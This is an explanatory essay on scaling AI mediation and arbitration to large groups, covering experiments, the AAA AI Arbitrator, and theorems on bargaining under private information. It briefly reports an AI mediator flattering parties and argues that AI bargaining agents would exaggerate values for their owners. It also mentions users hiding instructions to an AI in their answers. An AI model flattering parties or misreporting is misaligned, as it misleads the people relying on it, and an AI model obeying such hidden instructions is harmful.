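# Scaling AI mediation from two parties to large populations: what collective arbitration could and could not achieve

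## Mediation, arbitration and the difference that numbers make

In mediation, a neutral third party helps the people in a dispute agree on terms, while in arbitration the third party decides for them. Both are old practices, mostly used between two sides, and AI systems now do part of the work of each. An AI mediator can talk with each side in private, at any hour and for very little money. Collective arbitration would produce one binding decision for a dispute with hundreds, thousands or millions of parties. How well methods that work between two people would work at that size depends partly on the technology and partly on much older problems of incentives, voting and authority.

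### A venue and one neighbour

Suppose a music venue closes early and its owner wants to stay open late. Late opening would be worth 500 a month to the owner, and the only neighbour would need 300 a month to make up for the noise. If the owner pays the neighbour *p* each month, the owner gains 500 − *p* and the neighbour gains *p* − 300. Both gain whenever *p* is between 300 and 500. At 400, each is better off by 100. The total gain is 200 for any payment in that range, and the payment only determines how it is split. If the neighbour needed 600 to make up for the noise, no payment would leave both better off, and the venue should keep closing early.

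Each party knows only its own number, and the other cannot check it. Such knowledge is called private information. If the owner claims that late opening is worth 350 and the neighbour claims that the noise costs 450, they will reject a deal that would have helped both. A mediator can hear each side in confidence and propose 400 without revealing either figure, but the parties may still be tempted to misstate their numbers. An owner who expects the mediator to split the difference can report 400 instead of 500, which lowers the price to 350.

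Cash is only one way to settle the matter. The three proposals are early closing (E), late closing with soundproofing (S) and late closing with cash compensation (C). Early closing is also the status quo, which stays in place if the parties don't agree. Because either party can refuse a mediator's proposal and keep early closing, the proposal has to leave both at least as well off as early closing would. This condition is called voluntary participation.

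For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates about how they work. All 21 thought that a case suits mediation mainly when the parties are willing to take part. Thirteen said they meet each side privately, in caucuses, where they can ask awkward questions such as whether a party could pay what it is offering. Mediators have no power to decide anything, which Garcia Ayala and colleagues call "steering without agency", so they have to rely on trust and persuasion.

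If the owner and the neighbour took their case to an arbitrator, the arbitrator could order late closing with compensation of 320 a month, and the order would bind the neighbour even if they thought 320 was an insult. In commercial practice, the parties agree to accept the decision before they know what it will be.

Two more terms matter once a dispute has more than two sides. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons in which people may change their views before a decision. The owner might learn that the bass is what keeps the neighbour awake, and start to prefer soundproofing to paying. Aggregation combines many individual opinions, rankings or ratings into one collective result, as a vote count does. With two people there is hardly anything to aggregate, because they either agree or are tied one against one.

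### How well an AI mediates between two people

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested an AI mediator on a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, who wanted the jersey for a sick nephew, believes the seller sent the wrong one and asks for a refund. The seller replies that the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, so they must settle the refund, both reviews and who apologises. The 164 people who played the seller divided 100 points among these issues by how much they cared about each, and could earn a bonus for getting what they had said they wanted. OpenAI's GPT-4o always played the buyer.

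Fifty-five disputes had an AI mediator, 50 had a human mediator and 59 had none. The human mediators came from the same crowdsourcing site as the sellers and worked from a short page of instructions. The AI mediator used two models. After each message, the smaller model rated the need for an intervention from one to ten, and if the score was above seven, the larger model wrote the intervention.

The clearest result was that sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator spoke. On a scale from zero to one, their average negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the mediator's message to 0.18 just after. There was no significant change with human mediators, or over time in disputes without a mediator. However, a language model scored the messages, and its accuracy varied by emotion. When Hale and Gratch compared its scores with human ratings, the correlation was moderate for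 anger (0.58) but near zero for sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03), and the negative total included all three. For anger alone, the difference between conditions was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .07). The AI probably calmed people down somewhat, but the size of the effect is less certain than the averages suggest.

On whether the AI also found better deals, the evidence is thinner. Two parties can both gain from a trade when they care about different things: an owner who mainly wants Saturdays and a neighbour who mainly wants quiet weeknights have an easy bargain to strike. Hale and Gratch measured this potential by treating each side's points as a vector and taking one minus the cosine of the angle between the two:

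IP = 1 − (**b** · **s**) / (|**b**| |**s**|)

Here **b** and **s** are the buyer's and the seller's points. IP is 0 when their priorities match exactly, so every gain for one side is a loss for the other, and it rises towards 1 as their priorities diverge. The AI's advantage over human mediators in joint points (the two sides' scores added together) grew with IP, but this result was only marginally significant (p = .056). It was significant for the seller's points alone (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16). A plausible reason for an advantage is that the AI suggested a specific trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. One human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise, whereas the AI offered them a choice between a full refund on return of the jersey and a partial refund with both reviews updated.

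None of this clearly led to more agreements. The seller or buyer walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample this small (p = .53).

Hale and Gratch acknowledge two limits: an AI played the buyer, so results may differ when both sides are people, and the human mediators were novices. For larger disputes, it matters more that the mediators, both AI and human, could see both sides' points from the start. In the venue case, that would be like telling the mediator the numbers 500 and 300 at the outset, when finding them out is much of the job.

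*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), a smaller study, compares an AI with professional mediators at an earlier stage, the private talk a mediator has with each party before they all meet. In it, 38 students prepared for a dispute among three roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 to a human mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by a similar amount in both groups, and the AI was better at inferring what the students wanted (an average error of 0.61, against 0.95 for the humans). But the AI was too agreeable, with affirmation in some 37% of its messages, about twice the human rate. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI, and as less important after talking to a human. A mediator that flatters everyone in private could leave them harder to reconcile. In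 a second study, rewritten instructions reduced the affirmation to 17%. However, the other two roommates were fictional and Bergen and Kraus measured how well prepared people felt, so their result doesn't show whether a real trio would have reached a deal.

### Many disputes, or many parties to one

Bergen and Kraus built their system to talk with one party at a time and to know nothing about the others, so copies of it could interview every party to a dispute at once. Computers handle this kind of scale easily, but it is only one of two things people can mean when they say that AI dispute resolution "scales".

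If a million venues each have a dispute with one neighbour, those disputes are separate, and the outcome of one does not depend on any other. Twice as many cases need twice as much computing, and a mistake in one harms only its two parties. Dispute resolution at this kind of scale already exists. The American Arbitration Association counted 580,000 cases filed in 2025.

The Association also launched an AI system for commercial use, the AI Arbitrator, in November 2025. It initially handled only construction cases with two parties and written evidence. The announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), left multi-party proceedings to "future phases of development". The product page, *AI Arbitrator*, now includes other commercial cases, still with two parties and documents only. Both sides must opt in. Under the Association's *AI Led Arbitration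 Rules* (2026), the two sides file their arguments and evidence in turn and comment on the AI's summaries of them. The AI then drafts a decision with brief reasons. The arbitrator in the strict sense is still a person, who can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. A court can enter judgment on the signed decision.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. The Association now advertises cost savings of 35–45% and 20–25% faster resolution, but its product page does not state how many cases those figures are based on. Even if the system succeeded completely, we would learn little about larger disputes, because the rules allow the Association to remove any case with more than two parties.

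A conflict between one venue and a million neighbours is a single dispute. The venue's closing time applies to everyone, and terms that satisfy one street may enrage the next, so a system cannot decide each neighbour's case separately.

### What grows with the number of parties

Suppose everyone affected by the venue writes 200 words about it. The table gives some quantities for disputes of different sizes, counting the owner as a party.

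| Parties | Words to read | Pairs of parties | Possible vetoes if all must agree | Possible coalitions of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 45 | 10 | 1,013 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 | a number with 302 digits |
| 1,000,000 | 200 million | about 500 billion | 1,000,000 | a number with 301,030 digits |

The amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parties, and AI helps most with reading it. A human mediator would need days to read 200,000 words carefully, while a language model can process them in minutes.

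Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parties. With 1,000 parties, a mediator who talks with each one separately can hold 1,000 conversations instead of 499,500. The conflicts between the parties remain, though, and most of them no longer involve the owner. With ten parties, the owner belongs to nine of the 45 pairs. The other 36 are pairs of neighbours, who may disagree about whether they want soundproofing or cash, or about who deserves more of the cash. The two-party dispute had no conflicts between neighbours.

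If everyone must agree, each added party is one more person who can block the deal, including someone who blocks it only to be paid more (a holdout). The number of possible coalitions grows faster than anything else in the table, roughly doubling with each new party. Most will never form, but the residents of one street might form one, and a proposal that each of them would have accepted alone can fail once they realise they could demand more together.

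Each person's influence also shrinks as the group grows. Suppose the neighbours vote on late opening and everyone else votes as if by tossing a coin. One person's vote changes the result only when the others split evenly. The chance of that is about one in four with ten other voters, one in 40 with a thousand and one in 1,250 with a million. In a large group, it is far lower if opinion leans even slightly to one side. Yet becoming well informed takes longer in a larger group. At 250 words a minute, a resident would need 13 hours to read what 999 others had written. Few people will read for that long for a one-in-40 chance of changing a venue's closing time.

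### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin described a more general version of this problem, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) starts from his account. A democratic process should have political equality, so that each person's voice counts the same; inclusion, so that as many people as possible take part; and deliberation, so that people think the matter through before they decide. Fishkin claims that these goals conflict, and that existing institutions tend to secure two of them at the expense of the third.

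A referendum on the venue would include the whole town and count every vote equally, but most voters would have given the issue little thought. An open online forum would let anyone argue at length, though it would give the most weight to residents with free time or to an organised campaign by the venue's regulars. A panel of 20 residents chosen by lot could spend a weekend questioning a sound engineer and deliberating as equals, but it would leave out everyone else in town.

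Much of the tension comes from the time required. If 1,000 people each speak for five minutes and everyone listens, the meeting lasts 83 hours. With a million people, it lasts nine and a half years without breaks. As a real example of a thorough but slow process, Tessler and colleagues cite a public consultation that took 20 years to remake the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States and won wide praise from doctors and patients.

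Tessler and colleagues hope that AI could loosen the trilemma, because a system that reads everything and reports back reduces the time people spend listening. The system they have in mind is the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a group can jointly endorse. They argue that it could in principle serve very large groups, but the experiments behind it used small ones. They also warn that a language model's outputs are opaque and hard to predict, which can undermine the legitimacy of the result. In the venue case, a resident who reads one page instead of 200,000 words depends on whatever produced the page, and equal speaking time does not help her much if the summary omits her point.

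### Two sketches of what could come next

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes what tools for larger groups might look like. It is part of *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series of deliberately early designs. Two of the sketches are relevant to the venue.

The first, "fast facilitation", is for groups of 3 to 300. An AI system would briefly interview each person in private, map where they agree and disagree, do background research and work out whose input was most likely to change the map. It would then propose a statement or next step, which people could approve or complain about, and revise it until it had the broadest possible support. Forethought considers this fairly feasible but doubts that current models can already map any live discussion accurately. The tool would also have to beat simpler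 methods that use less AI, and withstand users who lie or hide instructions to the AI in their answers. Forethought suggests making the process transparent enough for participants to catch such abuse themselves. That seems more realistic for 30 colleagues than for 300 strangers, who have little idea of what is normal for one another.

The second sketch is "arbitrarily easy arbitration". People would write a clause into their contracts that sends any dispute to a neutral AI adjudicator. The adjudicator would gather documents, interview the parties, simulate a debate where reasonable perspectives conflict, and explain its decision. Money held in escrow could then be paid out automatically according to the decision. A party that objected could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, pay more for a review by human auditors, and finally go to court.

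Forethought names harder obstacles for arbitration. AI systems may not yet have good enough judgement when the stakes are high. They cannot weigh conflicting digital evidence about physical events, which for the venue might mean two noise recordings that cannot both be right. No one can yet verify that such a system is as neutral as the full version would need. People would have to trust it before they let it bind them on anything important, and the courts would have to enforce its decisions unless the contract enforced itself.

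The two sketches do not combine into a model of collective arbitration. Facilitation reaches 300 people, but they remain free to reject the resulting proposal. Arbitration produces a binding decision only for parties who agreed by contract beforehand. The residents of a town have signed no contract with the venue or with one another, and some would refuse if asked, so a collective arbitrator would need some other authority to bind them.

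## Why voluntary agreement gets harder as parties are added

A large group would not need a collective arbitrator to bind its members if they all agreed. If all the venue's neighbours could bargain quickly and cheaply, they might accept late opening in return for the right compensation. The hope of settling disputes through such bargaining goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, and AI agents have revived it.

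### The case for bargaining at scale

*Pollution Claim Settlements Reconsidered* (Goldlücke and Schmitz, 2018) revisits Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops. As with the venue and its single neighbour, a payment can leave both better off if the cattle earn more than the crops are worth. Coase claimed that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the efficient outcome, the one with the largest total of gains minus losses.

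George Stigler first stated this claim formally as the "Coase theorem" in 1966, according to FindLaw's encyclopedia entry. Guido Calabresi's 1968 version requires rational parties, no legal barriers to bargaining and no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. Economists have long disagreed about how much follows from the theorem. Farrell (1987) observed in *Information and the Coase Theorem* that some draw large conclusions about the proper scope of government, while others see a mere tautology.

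In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that disputes over noise and pollution end in blunt bans because the people affected can't easily find one another, state exact terms and make a deal binding. He thinks an AI agent could do all of this for each person. It could take into account that its owner tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, and negotiate with millions of other agents in moments. A delivery truck's agent would face a higher price for driving down a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay or take another route. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would have to find a price that every homeowner accepted.

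Others also expect AI to sharply reduce transaction costs. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect cheap agents to make market designs practical that used to be attractive only in theory. But they warn that the result may not be efficient where one person's choices affect others and people know different things. Both conditions apply to the venue. Its noise affects the neighbours, and even if they could talk to the owner for free, the owner still wouldn't know how much the noise bothers them.

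### Private information between two parties

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private information can defeat a bargain between just two people. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Each party knows their own value and regards the other's as an independent draw from a known range, in which any value is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal makes sense.
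- Both parties care only about their average gain in money, not about risk.
- Each can refuse after learning their own value.
- No outsider puts money in.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can close every deal that would benefit both parties and no others.

Suppose the owner's gain from late opening and a single neighbour's loss could each be anything from 0 to 100 a month, with equal probability. One way to make both honest is to let each one's report set the other's price. Whenever the reported gain exceeds the reported loss, the venue opens late, the owner pays the reported loss and the neighbour receives the reported gain. Neither can improve their own price by lying. But if the gain is 60 and the loss is 40, the owner pays 40 and the neighbour receives 60, leaving a shortfall of 20 because each party receives the deal's entire net gain of 20. The shortfall averages 16.7,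 and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can achieve full efficiency here with a smaller subsidy.

Without a subsidy, some deals must fail even though the gain exceeds the loss. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, report that the best procedure for this case captures 84% of the possible gains, and closes a deal only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 25. One such procedure is a simple game in which each side names a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the owner's is higher. In equilibrium, a neighbour with a loss of 40 asks for 51.7 and an owner with a gain of 60 offers 48.3, so they don't trade, although a deal would have produced a net gain of 20.

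More rounds of talks, or private meetings with a mediator, would not help. Any procedure is equivalent to one in which both sides report their values to a coordinator, who then makes the moves they would have made themselves. Because of this equivalence, which economists call the revelation principle, a proof about honest reporting to a coordinator also covers every kind of haggling, including through an AI mediator.

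Experiments with people are consistent with the theorem, at least in direction. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, McKelvey and Page (2000) had pairs of people bargain with and without full knowledge of each other's values. Private information made the outcomes significantly less efficient. The results fitted a generalised version of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem better than they fitted Coase's prediction.

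### Many neighbours who can each refuse

A loss of 16% would be tolerable, but the loss can be much greater in a larger group. Suppose each neighbour's loss from late opening is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 a month, independently of the others. Everyone knows that late opening is worth 60 per neighbour to the owner, which is 600 with ten neighbours and 60,000 with a thousand. Since the average loss is 50, late opening is almost certainly efficient in a large group.

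The owner offers each neighbour 60, which is all that late opening is worth. A neighbour accepts if their loss is below 60. With one neighbour, the offer succeeds with probability 0.6 and fails only when the loss is greater than the gain. With ten neighbours, the probability that all of them accept is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The table compares this with how often late opening is efficient and with the best any voluntary scheme could do.

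| Neighbours | Late opening is efficient | All accept a flat offer of 60 | Best possible voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically zero | practically zero |

The last column illustrates a general result. As the number of people grows, the probability that they agree to an efficient change falls towards zero. *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) shows this for a plant that has to compensate the residents around it, and *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows it for any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. The second paper includes an example in which the probability goes to zero even though everyone knows from the start that a yes would be efficient.

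Most of the conditions carry over from the two-party theorem: people know their own losses when they decide whether to take part, those losses are independent, everyone can refuse, and no outsider covers a deficit. The two new conditions are that the total amount at stake grows in proportion to the size of the group, as it does when each extra neighbour adds another 60 of benefit and another possible loss, and that some people's losses can exceed the benefit per head.

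Adding parties doesn't cause the failure by itself. In an ordinary market, private information matters less as more people join. Ausubel and colleagues cite a result that with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, the inefficiency shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*². A seller who asks too much for a used bicycle loses the sale to another seller. But the venue's owner can't replace a neighbour who asks too much, because the noise reaches that neighbour's bedroom whatever the others have agreed.

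This is also why holdouts are hard to deal with. One neighbour may ask for 95 because the music keeps her awake, while another sleeps through it and asks for 95 in the hope of getting it. A mediator who can't tell them apart has to treat both alike.

### The price of honesty

It might seem better to pay people according to their losses, say 20 to those who lose 20 and 80 to those who lose 80. That would cost 50 per neighbour on average, which the owner could easily afford.

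But the neighbours have to report their own losses. With a thousand of them, one report barely affects whether the venue opens late, so everyone will report whatever brings the largest payment. To keep them honest, the scheme has to pay them all the same amount. Since anyone can refuse, that amount has to satisfy a neighbour who loses 100. The scheme therefore costs 100 per neighbour, but the owner has only 60 for each.

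In smaller groups, a report does affect the decision, which makes honesty cheaper. The average cost of honestly buying the agreement of a neighbour with loss *c* is

*c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

where *F*(*c*) is the proportion of neighbours whose loss is below *c*, and *f*(*c*) is the probability density at *c*. The second term is there because everyone with a smaller loss could claim to lose *c*, and has to receive enough not to. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, calls this extra amount a "virtual cost". In the example, *F*(*c*) is *c*/100 and *f*(*c*) is 1/100, so the virtual cost is *c* and the total is 2*c*.

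The owner can pay 60 per neighbour, so the average loss when the venue opens late can't exceed 30. With ten neighbours, the most permissive rule that meets this limit allows late opening when the average loss is below about 33, which happens 3.4% of the time. With a hundred neighbours, the average loss is almost always close to 50, and the chance that it is low enough to allow late opening is less than one in a hundred billion.

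This result doesn't depend much on the losses being uniformly distributed. For any continuous distribution that starts at zero, the loss and the virtual cost together average the largest possible loss, which is 100 here. In a large group, voluntary agreement therefore depends on the most sensitive person who might be living there, even if most people hardly notice the noise.

### Starting from the right to make noise

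So far the neighbours have held the right to quiet. Suppose instead that the owner has the right to open late, and the neighbours have to pay for early closing. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains how this reverses the incentive to misstate losses. People who expect compensation overstate their losses, as in Rob's analysis, while people who have to contribute understate them and hope that others will pay, as in Mailath and Postlewaite's.

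As a result, contributions can be very small. Suppose early closing is worth between 0 and 100 to each of 10,000 neighbours, or about 500,000 in total. No voluntary scheme can collect more than about 2,300 from them on average. Xi and Xie (2021) show in *Strength in Numbers* that the most a scheme can collect grows only with the square root of the number of people. The chance of getting what they want falls to zero if its cost grows faster than that, but an almost efficient scheme exists if the cost grows more slowly.

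This makes soundproofing (S) more promising than compensation (C). Soundproofing the building costs roughly the same whether 100 or 10,000 people live nearby, so extra neighbours make it easier to pay for, as long as the soundproofing harms none of them. Compensation costs more with each additional neighbour.

In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a profit-maximising firm that doesn't know how likely people are to value a public good highly and plans for the worst cases first. This caution leads to efficient outcomes when such a firm sells ordinary goods or runs an auction. But when it provides a public good to a large group at a constant cost per head, people are likely to get the good only if nearly all of them value it highly.

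### When the obstacle disappears

The theorems do not apply if everyone knows that the deal is good for every party. If no neighbour could lose more than 60, they would all accept a flat offer of 60 each. Nobody would need to report anything, and a thousand neighbours would be no harder to satisfy than one. For two parties, Marx (2024) proves that if the gap between their ranges of possible values is large enough, bargaining never breaks down, regardless of who owns what or how much bargaining power each side has.

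Falling just short of this condition can still leave a fair chance of agreement in a large group, but that chance shrinks as the group grows. Suppose losses could go up to 61. With a thousand neighbours, a flat offer of 60 would have about a one in 15 million chance of satisfying everyone, while the best possible scheme would succeed 44% of the time. With ten thousand neighbours, the best scheme would succeed 0.6% of the time.

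Another solution is to drop the assumption that losses are independent. If bad sound insulation affects the whole street, the neighbours' losses are correlated, so the mediator can check each report against the others. Pesendorfer shows that large groups can then reach the efficient outcome, even if no one has to pay in.

However, few real neighbours would accept these payments. Suppose each neighbour loses either 0 or 100, and the proportion who lose 100 is equally likely to be anything from none to all. With a thousand neighbours, the cheapest scheme of this kind pays those who report a loss of 100 only if all thousand report it. Each would then receive about 18,000, even though the venue would be closing early anyway. Someone who really loses 100 has about a one in 500 chance of this payment, and that chance is meant to make up for all the nights when the venue stays open late and they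 get nothing. The mediator also has to know exactly how the losses are related. Neeman (2004) adds that schemes based on correlation assume that a person's beliefs about others reveal their own preferences. He gives an example of a voluntary public good in which they don't, and in which the advantage of correlation disappears.

Splitting the initial right can also help. If the venue starts with the right to open late on half of all nights, a neighbour can't be sure whether they will end up being paid to accept more late nights or paying for fewer. The temptations to overstate and understate then partly cancel out. Neeman (1999) gives an example with a factory and 15 residents in which voluntary bargaining is efficient if the factory starts with the right to between 53.1% and 53.8% of full production. When he slightly changes the shape of the residents' losses and the firm's profits, no split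 works. Neeman notes that efficient splits, where they exist, remain efficient after small changes in circumstances, but a town would need to know a lot about its residents to find one.

### Krier's answers to holdouts

Krier suggests that homeowners deal with the neighbour who names an absurd price by forming a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the minimum they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer for the whole group. If the deal goes through, everyone receives the same price. Krier argues that members therefore do best by entering their true minimum, since inflating it could prevent the deal and wouldn't increase their payout.

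In the venue case, a common price that satisfies everyone must be at least the highest honest minimum. That minimum averages about 91 among ten neighbours and almost 100 among a thousand. The owner can pay 60, so the club succeeds exactly as often as the flat offer did. The club could accept a lower price, such as the average of the members' figures, but it would then be accepting a deal on behalf of members who lose by it. Paying each member their own figure would directly reward exaggeration.

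In a large group, the risk of making the deal fail is also too small to keep people honest. Suppose the club accepts whenever its members' figures average less than 60. With a thousand honest members, the total will be close to 50,000, below the limit of 60,000. One member can add 50 to their figure with practically no risk, but if they all do it, the deal fails. A loyal AI agent would exaggerate too if that served its owner, and could work out the odds better than a person.

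Another weakness of voluntary clubs is that outsiders can enjoy a public good that only members pay for. If the neighbours formed a club to pay for early closing, those who stayed out would get the same quiet for free. Konishi and Shinohara (2014) studied such groups and found that, for many ways of sharing the costs, the amount provided falls to zero as the population grows.

Krier also proposes a tax on declared values. Someone who values a loss at $10 million would regularly pay a percentage of that amount. This would discourage exaggeration, but honest people with large losses would pay as well. At 10%, a neighbour who truthfully reports a loss of 90 pays 9 a month to keep the quiet she already had, so the scheme can leave her worse off even if the venue never opens late.

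Another proposal would require people who block a deal to reimburse those who would have gained from it. With a thousand neighbours, late opening creates a net gain of about 10,000 a month. A neighbour who loses 90 and is offered 60 would be 30 worse off if she accepted, but might owe thousands if she refused, so few people in her position would refuse. The tax and the reimbursement may well be good policy, but they work by making refusal expensive. The theorem does not apply to them because they give up voluntary participation, which was the attraction of bargaining.

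Krier accepts some of these limits. He says that people must decide collectively who starts with which rights, that courts must enforce the deals, and that stopping minorities from holding majorities hostage will take "clever mechanisms". He also wants equal votes, rather than prices, to settle questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. The case for using agents remains strong where only a few parties are affected, or where everyone clearly gains.

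### The expected externality mechanism

In 1979, Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, described a scheme that is efficient and needs no outside money, as long as nobody can opt out. It is known as the expected externality mechanism. For the venue, it would work like this:

1. Everyone reports their gain or loss, and the venue opens late if the reported gains exceed the reported losses.
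2. For each person, the arbitrator calculates how much everyone else can expect to gain in total, given that person's report and assuming that the others are honest. That person receives this amount.
3. Each person also pays an equal share of the amounts the others receive.

If *E*ᵢ is the amount that person *i* receives in step 2, and *N* is the number of people including the owner, the net payment to *i* is

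*E*ᵢ − (sum of the other people's *E*) / (*N* − 1)

These net payments always add up to zero. Steps 1 and 2 together make each person's interest the same as the group's, because each person gets their own result plus what everyone else can expect. Step 3 doesn't affect the incentive to report honestly, since nobody's own report changes what they pay in that step. For the same reason, the arbitrator can add fixed compensation from the owner to each neighbour.

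With ten neighbours, someone who reports a loss of 100 instead of 0 reduces the chance of late opening from 96% to 72%. On average, they also receive about 15 less, which is the amount their report costs everyone else. This reduction stops people from exaggerating, while the fixed compensation makes up for the noise.

With a thousand neighbours, a single report changes almost nothing, so the adjustments nearly vanish. An arbitrator could order late opening and have the owner pay each neighbour 55. The owner would gain 5 per neighbour, and the neighbours would gain 5 each on average. But the 45% of neighbours who lose more than 55 from the noise would be worse off, by 22.5 on average and by as much as 45. Myerson and Satterthwaite pointed out that under d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme, people who already know their own preferences may expect to do worse than with no deal.

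Neeman (1999) also concludes that compulsory arbitration makes efficiency much easier to reach, and calculates that in large groups the coercion can be tiny. However, he measures coercion against a starting right that he chooses to suit the outcome. If late opening is worth more than the average loss, as it is here, his formula starts the venue with almost the full right to open late. The light sleepers then count as hardly coerced, because they started with almost no right to quiet.

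People could also agree to the scheme before they know what they stand to lose. A neighbour who knows only that her loss will be somewhere between 0 and 100 expects it to average 50, and would accept 55. As Goldlücke and Schmitz note, private information does no harm if it arrives only after the parties have signed, provided that payments can be made freely in both directions. In their own model, when residents can't be made to pay the polluter, the polluter may take its share of the gains by polluting too much. Tenants of a building that is still under construction could sign such an agreement, but people who have lived next to the venue for years already know how much the noise disturbs their sleep.

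## How an AI mediator writes a statement that a small group accepts

Before anyone names a price, a mediator could help the venue's owner and neighbours look for a written position that they would all endorse. The Habermas Machine, the system that might loosen Fishkin's trilemma, writes such group statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built and tested it at Google DeepMind with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, as they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The data date from 2023 and the language models are now several generations old, but later systems still borrow the design.

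### From private opinions to a group statement

Suppose the owner and four neighbours use the system to discuss whether the venue should stay open late. The process takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each of the five writes an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words.
2. A large language model reads all five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model reads one person's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
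4. The system holds a simulated election, with the five predicted rankings as votes, and keeps the winning draft. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several statements to show.
5. The five people rank these statements themselves, and a real election picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the favourite. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements in the same way, and the group ranks those too.
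7. Everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised winner.

The five never talk to one another. Like a human mediator who holds caucuses, the system hears each of them separately.

To train the smaller model, Tessler and colleagues used rankings from earlier participants. The model gives every draft a score *r* for each person, and the scores have to fit the choices people made between pairs of drafts. The chance that a person prefers draft *a* to draft *b* is

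1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ₐ − *r*_b))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when one leads by a point. The election uses only the order of each person's scores. An earlier system combined the scores themselves, which assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people and may reward those who exaggerate their dislikes.

The drafting model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly, but the simulated election increased people's endorsement more than the drafting did (Tessler and colleagues, 2026). The small 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model not specially trained for the task.

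If the model misinterprets a neighbour who writes in non-standard English, it predicts her rankings incorrectly. The simulated election then counts the wrong votes for her, and she may never see the statement she would have liked best. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings.

### Choosing between nearly identical drafts

Sixteen drafts written from the same five opinions will probably include some that differ by only a few words. Ordinary voting handles such near-copies badly. Suppose a group of nine ranks three drafts, one for soundproofing, one for quiet weeknights and one for compensation.

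| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Soundproofing | Weeknights | Compensation |
| 3 | Weeknights | Compensation | Soundproofing |
| 2 | Compensation | Soundproofing | Weeknights |

If everyone votes for their first choice, soundproofing wins with four votes. But if there is a second soundproofing draft with slightly different wording, and the four supporters split evenly between the two versions, the weeknights draft wins with three votes, although nobody has changed their mind.

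The Habermas Machine avoids this by using a rule that *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes in detail. The rule first compares the drafts in pairs. Soundproofing beats weeknights by 6 to 3, and weeknights beats compensation by 7 to 2, but compensation beats soundproofing by 5 to 4. Each draft loses to another, so these comparisons alone don't produce a winner.

The rule therefore also counts indirect wins through chains of comparisons, and each chain has the strength of its weakest link. The strongest chain from soundproofing to compensation goes through weeknights, with links of 6 and 7, so its strength is 6. The strongest chain from compensation to soundproofing is the direct win of 5, so soundproofing ranks above compensation. Soundproofing also ranks above weeknights, because its direct win has a strength of 6 and the chain back through compensation, with links of 7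 and 5, has a strength of 5, so soundproofing wins.

In symbols, let *N*[*x*, *y*] be the number of people who prefer *x* to *y*. The strength of *a* against *b* is

*P*[*a*, *b*] = the maximum, over all chains from *a* to *b*, of the smallest *N*[*x*, *y*] in the chain

and *a* is a winner if *P*[*a*, *b*] is at least as large as *P*[*b*, *a*] for every other draft *b*.

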